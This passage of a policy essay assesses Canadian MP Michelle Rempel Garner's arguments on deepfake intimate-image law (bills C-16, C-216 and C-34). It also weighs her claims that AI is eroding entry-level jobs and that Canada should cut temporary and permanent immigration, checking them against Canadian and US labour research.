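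The first draft of C-16 still did not cover images of people who are "nearly nude", and neither did C-216. British Columbia's law on intimate images, which lets victims seek civil remedies, does cover them. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, were making sexualized pictures of real people, often in underwear or bikinis rather than nude. X later stopped Grok from altering real people's images in this way, according to The Tyee (2026).

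In May 2026 the Commons justice committee added "nearly nude" and an explicit reference to AI software to the bill. Patricia Lattanzio, the justice minister's parliamentary secretary, supported the wider definition, but Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the phrase was too imprecise, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada tightens proposed deepfake law to cover ‘nearly nude’ AI images*. The amendment also applies to real photographs, so it might now cover a picture like the one of the wife in a bra.

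Rempel Garner said in April 2026 that she had been repeating her point about deepfakes for three years, though it was closer to two and a half. The government has since accepted that she was right about the law. The Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* states that the old offence did not apply to sexual deepfakes.

C-16 passed the Commons by 192 votes to 133 on 11 June 2026 and became law a week later, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-16, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2025). The deepfake provision took effect on 18 July. Under the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), the maximum sentence for sharing an intimate image, real or fake, is now ten years, and threatening to share one is also a crime. The maximum is 14 years for images made during or just after an aggravated sexual assault, and the wording of that provision is almost identical to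 Rempel Garner's.

The change came 31 months after her essay. Most of that time passed before the government introduced C-16, which Parliament then took only about six months to pass, even though the bill also dealt with femicide, mandatory minimum sentences and court delays. This supports her complaint about governments more than her complaint about the speed of legislatures.

C-16 does not ban the creation of deepfakes, although some members told the House that it would. A person who makes one and keeps it commits no offence under section 162.1. The site privacylawyer.ca also warns that the provision may be open to a constitutional challenge, because people use AI images for political satire and the existing defence of serving the public good is probably too narrow to protect them. The committee's amendment adds to that risk because the provision might now cover a realistic fake of a minister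 in swimming trunks.

### Getting the images taken down

In Capital Current's *As debate rages over AI, deepfakes unleash new wave of sexual exploitation*, Slane says it is hard for criminal law to help when nobody knows where an image came from. Even with a known suspect, a trial can take years while the image continues to spread. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who co-chaired the government's advisory group on online harms, told CP24 that many victims do not want a criminal case at all. "They just want it quickly taken down," she said, and she considers a regulator an effective way to do that.

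A criminal court judge can order whoever runs a computer system to delete an intimate image, and C-216 would have extended this power to false images. But the system must be within the court's jurisdiction, and someone has to bring each image before a judge. Tribunals offer another way to get images removed. According to *When the internet refuses to forget* (Williams, 2025), a British Columbia tribunal fined X $100,000 in September 2025 for refusing to remove an intimate image permanently. The tribunal could act without a national regulator, but X's refusal suggests that a large platform may not obey a single order.

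The government returned to the idea of a regulator on 10 June 2026, the day before C-16 passed the Commons. Its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce duties on social media and chatbot companies (Government of Canada, 2026). Platforms would have to make certain sexual content inaccessible, and users could complain to the commission if a platform's response was inadequate. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) argues mainly that technology changes quickly, so specialists in a separate body should write the rules and check compliance. *Would you support your child being banned from social media?* (2026), in the *BC Medical Journal*, expected Parliament to debate the bill in the fall.

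Critics object to the breadth of the commission's other powers. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026) warns of identity checks for every Canadian on social media, extensive monitoring of private conversations with AI, and a regulator with largely undefined power to censor speech. A takedown power limited to sexual images would avoid most of these objections, since it would need neither age checks nor access to private chats.

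Rempel Garner distrusts regulators with open-ended powers, as she did with AIDA, and C-216 would leave enforcement mainly to prosecutors, courts and private lawsuits. The bill's duty of care covers only minors. The woman in her essay's title could see her ex prosecuted, but she would have no quick way to make a platform remove the images he sent.

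## Entry-level jobs, AI and immigration levels

In the summer of 2025, Rempel Garner argued that AI was eliminating the junior jobs in which young people learn a profession, and that Canada should therefore sharply cut temporary foreign labour. She had warned about white-collar jobs since December 2022, but at first she proposed training, including in how to write prompts. By 2025 she considered that kind of advice out of date because AI companies had moved on to systems that plan and act without waiting for a prompt. Retraining was risky if nobody could say which skills would last, and she turned to reducing the number of people competing for the remaining jobs.

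### The argument of 2025

Rempel Garner was replying to a *Globe and Mail* column by Andrew Coyne, "A shrinking population is hardly what this country needs right now." She thought he had ignored two obvious problems: about one in five students returning to school in the fall could not find work, and almost 20% of the Canadian workforce was in the country on temporary visas. The first figure matches the unemployment rate for returning students in May 2025, so she probably wrote the essay in June or early July.

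She said a third problem, AI, was keeping her up at night. Her evidence came from people she knew. One was the lawyer whose clients were balking at paying for junior associates. An accountant told her that their firm had drastically cut hiring of new graduates. A management consultant's office had hired no junior associates that year, for the first time. The consultant said it would choose any it did hire for their contacts, which people starting out rarely have, and not for their writing or research.

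She then cited forecasts that the trend would get much worse. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10% to 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, expected AI to take over "mundane" white-collar work within ten years. The consulting firm McKinsey projected that 30% of current American jobs could be automated by 2030, and the bank Goldman Sachs put the figure at up to 50% by 2045.

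These forecasts are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. The McKinsey and Goldman Sachs figures describe what machines could do, and employers often take years to adopt what is technically possible. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true, but Canadian unemployment was 6.5% in June 2026.

Rempel Garner wrote that the only skills experts agreed would keep someone employable were critical thinking and problem solving, which people acquire over decades of senior work. Young people normally work their way up to senior roles by researching and drafting for someone else. She asked how anyone would reach those roles if AI did the drafting.

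Employers have a reason to let this happen, because training a junior is expensive and the junior may leave for a competitor. Each firm would therefore prefer that others did the training. Experts in Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) similarly warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders dries up. But Rempel Garner did not consider that firms could also change what juniors do, for example by having them check and correct the AI's drafts.

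Rempel Garner concluded that where employers still need entry-level workers, they should hire Canadians unless the circumstances are "extremely exceptional". She therefore argued that the government should "immediately and massively curtail" temporary foreign labour, in which she included low-skilled workers and asylum claimants with work permits. She also criticized the Liberal platform for offering retraining only to mid-career workers, when many young people might never reach mid-career.

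Her figure of almost 20% is too high. Temporary residents rose from 3.3% of the population in 2018 to 7.5% in 2024, according to Unpublished's *Canada has a demographics problem. Is immigration still the answer?* That is about three million people. Even if all of them, including children, had been working, they would have made up only about 14% of a labour force of roughly 22 million. A share near 20% is closer to the figure for all immigrants, including those who settled long ago. *Ottawa sets target to keep Canada labour force 25 per cent immigrant* (Hopper, 2025) reports that the government wants immigrants and refugees to make up at least a quarter of the labour force. Her argument could still hold with a smaller number, because temporary residents make up a larger share of people looking for entry-level work than of the labour force as a whole.

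### What has happened to young workers

Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 reached 14.6% in September 2025, which Statistics Canada (2026) describes as the highest rate since 2010 outside the pandemic. But office AI could hardly have affected some of the groups with the worst figures. Returning students aged 15 and 16 had an unemployment rate of 31.4% that July, according to MoneySense's *“Generation screwed”?*. The same article covers a report in which Desjardins, a Quebec financial group, blamed gig work and rapid population growth along with AI.

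In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) tested the AI explanation. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI might do and by whether it was more likely to assist or replace the worker. Between November 2022 and December 2025, the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, compared with 10% for those aged 30 to 49. The populations of the two age groups had grown at similar rates, so young people were falling behind in employment. But they fell behind about equally in jobs that AI might take over and in jobs where it could do little of the work, which suggests that something other than AI was holding most of them back.

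Programming was an exception. The number of coders aged 30 to 49 rose while the number under 30 stagnated, roughly as one would expect from Rempel Garner's argument. Statistics Canada studied the question again in the autumn of 2026, and MoneySense reported that it found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring. The news site Head Topics reported in November that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

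The Bank of Canada found more cause for concern when it looked at how easily unemployed people find work rather than at the total number of jobs, which changes slowly. Its economists estimated that in 2015–19, unemployed people from an occupation fully exposed to AI had a job-finding rate 2.2 percentage points lower than those from an occupation not exposed at all. By 2025 the gap was 13.9 points. No real occupation is at either extreme, so actual differences are smaller. The rate at which people lost or left their jobs barely differed between the two, so the problem was in hiring, as in Rempel Garner's anecdotes.

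The Bank's estimate covers workers of all ages, although the Bank notes that young people are more likely to be in exposed occupations. The comparison begins before ChatGPT's release and spans a pandemic, a surge in immigration and a trade conflict. The Bank calls its results early signals and does not attribute them to AI alone.

The best evidence for her view comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The economists attributed the gap mainly to reduced hiring, and found the declines concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. They first reported the pattern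 in August 2025, so Rempel Garner was hearing about something like it at dinner parties before there was much research.

Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, disputes their interpretation. He told Carmichael, a columnist at The Logic, that other factors such as higher interest rates matter more. The August 2026 revision somewhat weakens that objection, because it accounts for exposure to interest-rate increases and still finds the gap. Other problems are harder to dismiss: the gap shrinks when the economists control for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They don't present the gap as proof of cause. It also may not carry over to Canada. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites research by TD, a Canadian bank, in which exposed jobs in sectors that use a lot of AI did better than their American counterparts.

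In *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?*, written for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Wyonch (2026) is sceptical that it will. About 19% of Canadian businesses use AI, up from 12% a year earlier, and 89.4% of those that adopted it in 2025 reported no resulting change in employment. She expects a slow, uneven transition that leaves people better off, as earlier technologies did.

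The 89.4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because firms can shut out new graduates while cutting few or no jobs. A firm loses only one job if it replaces two departing juniors with one experienced hire and a chatbot, and none if it replaces a junior with a senior. Wyonch accepts that AI is disrupting early careers most, but she wants to address this through AI literacy and job-specific training.

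On this evidence, AI has probably made it harder to start out in programming and perhaps in some other office jobs, but it doesn't explain most of Canada's youth unemployment. Youth unemployment went back above 14% in February 2026, but young people gained 33,000 jobs in June, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian youth found more work in June. Here's which sectors are hiring* (2026). Karamali's *Youth unemployment is falling across Canada* (2026) reported further improvement in August. AI was becoming more capable throughout, while the number of new temporary residents had fallen. This fits her claim about immigration better than her claim about AI, though a few months of better hiring can't settle either.

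### Whether cutting temporary labour would help

Her argument is weakest in connecting the jobs AI threatens to the jobs temporary workers do. The Bank of Canada lists data entry clerks, receptionists and accounting clerks among the workers most exposed to AI, and roofers and carpenters among the least. Mehdi and Frenette also put chefs, cashiers and bartenders in the low-exposure group. Nelson Voice's *The future belongs to trades and hands-on skills* points out that many temporary foreign workers are on farms or in entry-level service jobs, and argues that cutting their numbers may not help unemployed graduates.

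Rempel Garner's own examples have the same problem. *A Coder Built a Job-Posting Website* (Khan, 2025) reports that she posted job advertisements on X almost daily for a month from late August 2025 and implied that they were fraudulent. One was for six cooks at a Boston Pizza in the Ottawa area, at $17.20 to $23 an hour. Canadians might well want those jobs, but AI is not taking them, and kitchen work won't teach an accounting graduate to audit a company.

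A cut could still help indirectly. Graduates who can't get office work look for other jobs, and with fewer temporary workers they would face less competition in restaurants and shops. Those jobs would give them an income and some work experience, but would not replace the professional training she was worried about.

Temporary residents also work in retail sales and customer service, which employ many young people and are fairly exposed to AI. International students who stay after graduating from a Canadian university can compete with their Canadian classmates for junior positions in accounting or software. If AI is the reason for cutting immigration, these graduates are a more logical target than farm workers or cooks, but she directed the essay mostly at "low-skilled" workers.

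Employers say that young Canadians don't want the jobs that go to temporary foreign workers. Fleguel (2026), in *Canadian youth don't want the jobs filled by temporary foreign workers*, reports research to that effect from the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which calls the foreign worker program a "scapegoat". The federation represents small businesses, some of which rely on the program. Whether people want a job also depends on the pay. The Globe and Mail (2025) argued that the program lets companies avoid raising wages enough to attract workers in Canada and keep them. On that view, young people's reluctance partly results from the program.

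Higher wages would draw in more young Canadians, but they would also lead some employers to hire fewer people or buy machines instead. Youth employment would probably rise, though by less than the number of permits withdrawn. Employers might find nobody for remote or seasonal farm work.

One argument for cutting temporary immigration doesn't depend on AI. C.D. Howe Institute's *Liberal immigration plan needs more clarity* notes that unemployment among temporary workers aged 25 to 54 was approaching 10%, almost twice the rate for Canadian-born workers. When so many temporary workers already in the country can't find work, admitting more is hard to justify as a response to labour shortages. This supports her policy better than the forecasts about white-collar work do.

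A more direct remedy for graduates shut out of office jobs would be to help them get the experience that employers no longer provide. A writer in Policy Options (2025), whose first job involved editing videos and building a donor database, expects AI to do nearly all such work soon and recommends more real-world work experience for students. Rempel Garner had dismissed training partly because nobody knew what to teach. Work placements avoid some of this problem because students learn what the job currently requires, but they too depend on employers having useful work for junior staff.

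### From temporary workers to immigration levels

Rempel Garner's February 2026 essay was mainly about immigration levels. She had made much the same complaint about Ottawa's annual targets in the 2025 essay. But in 2025 she wrote of "anticipated" disruption, and by February she was treating the change in the economy as having already happened. The Canadian figures available that winter did not show a change on that scale.

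Turning the principle into a number is difficult. The Conservatives had earlier promised to tie immigration to the supply of homes and jobs, but Tom Kmiec, then their immigration critic, would not name a figure. "Whatever it comes out to, that will be the number," he told the Western Standard. Such a formula could account for AI through the number of jobs, but total employment can grow while junior hiring falls, as happened with Canadian programmers. The formula would then raise immigration while employers were turning graduates away. A better formula would track the hiring of young people in each occupation, but officials would still have to guess how much AI would change that hiring over the years a plan covers.

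The government had meanwhile moved much closer to her position, mainly because of pressure on housing and public services. It cut the number of new temporary residents by about half in 2025, according to Unpublished's *Policymakers should be prepared for a 'new reality' after immigration cuts* (2026). It also lowered its target for permanent residents from a peak of more than 472,000 to 380,000 in 2026 and 365,000 in 2027, and planned to admit 155,000 new international students in 2026, barely half as many as the year before.

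In June 2026 Rempel Garner went further and called for abolishing the Temporary Foreign Worker program. She also opposed a plan to expand Express Entry, the system for selecting skilled immigrants, saying in a Conservative Party of Canada statement that it would push young people further from good jobs. That opposition fits her argument about AI better than her demand about cooks does, because skilled immigrants are more likely to seek office work. But Express Entry rewards experience, so many of the people it selects compete with mid-career Canadians rather than new graduates.

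By October she was also calling for Canada to admit fewer permanent residents and to track when temporary residents leave. Baxter (2026), in *Conservatives call for cuts to permanent residency admissions in immigration plan*, reports that she wanted more emphasis on integrating newcomers to restore trust in the system and ease social tensions. Carney had suggested to the *New York Times* that immigration would rise, and she replied in the Conservative Party of Canada's *MP Rempel Garner* (2026) that levels "must go way down, not up".

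The case for higher immigration, which Coyne put to Rempel Garner in a 2025 column, rests largely on Canada's aging population. Canadians have few children, so without newcomers there will be fewer workers to support each retired person. In Century Initiative's *Should we keep immigration near zero or rethink the plan?* (2026), Lisa Lalande therefore asks for long-term planning instead of "short-term political retreat".

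This case is weaker if AI replaces as many workers as Rempel Garner fears, because Canadian offices would need fewer recruits from abroad. But an older population needs nurses and tradespeople, whose jobs are among the least exposed to AI. Her argument therefore better supports changing which workers Canada admits than admitting fewer overall.

It is also compatible with a proposal from the other side of the debate. The Line's *Will Mark Carney bring immigration into the growth conversation?* recommends selecting immigrants for their ability to succeed in Canada instead of for the skills employers currently lack. If nobody knows which skills will be useful in ten years, as she wrote, selecting people to fill today's vacancies makes little sense. Ottawa can revise its targets every year as the evidence on AI improves, but the permanent residents it admits now will need work for decades.
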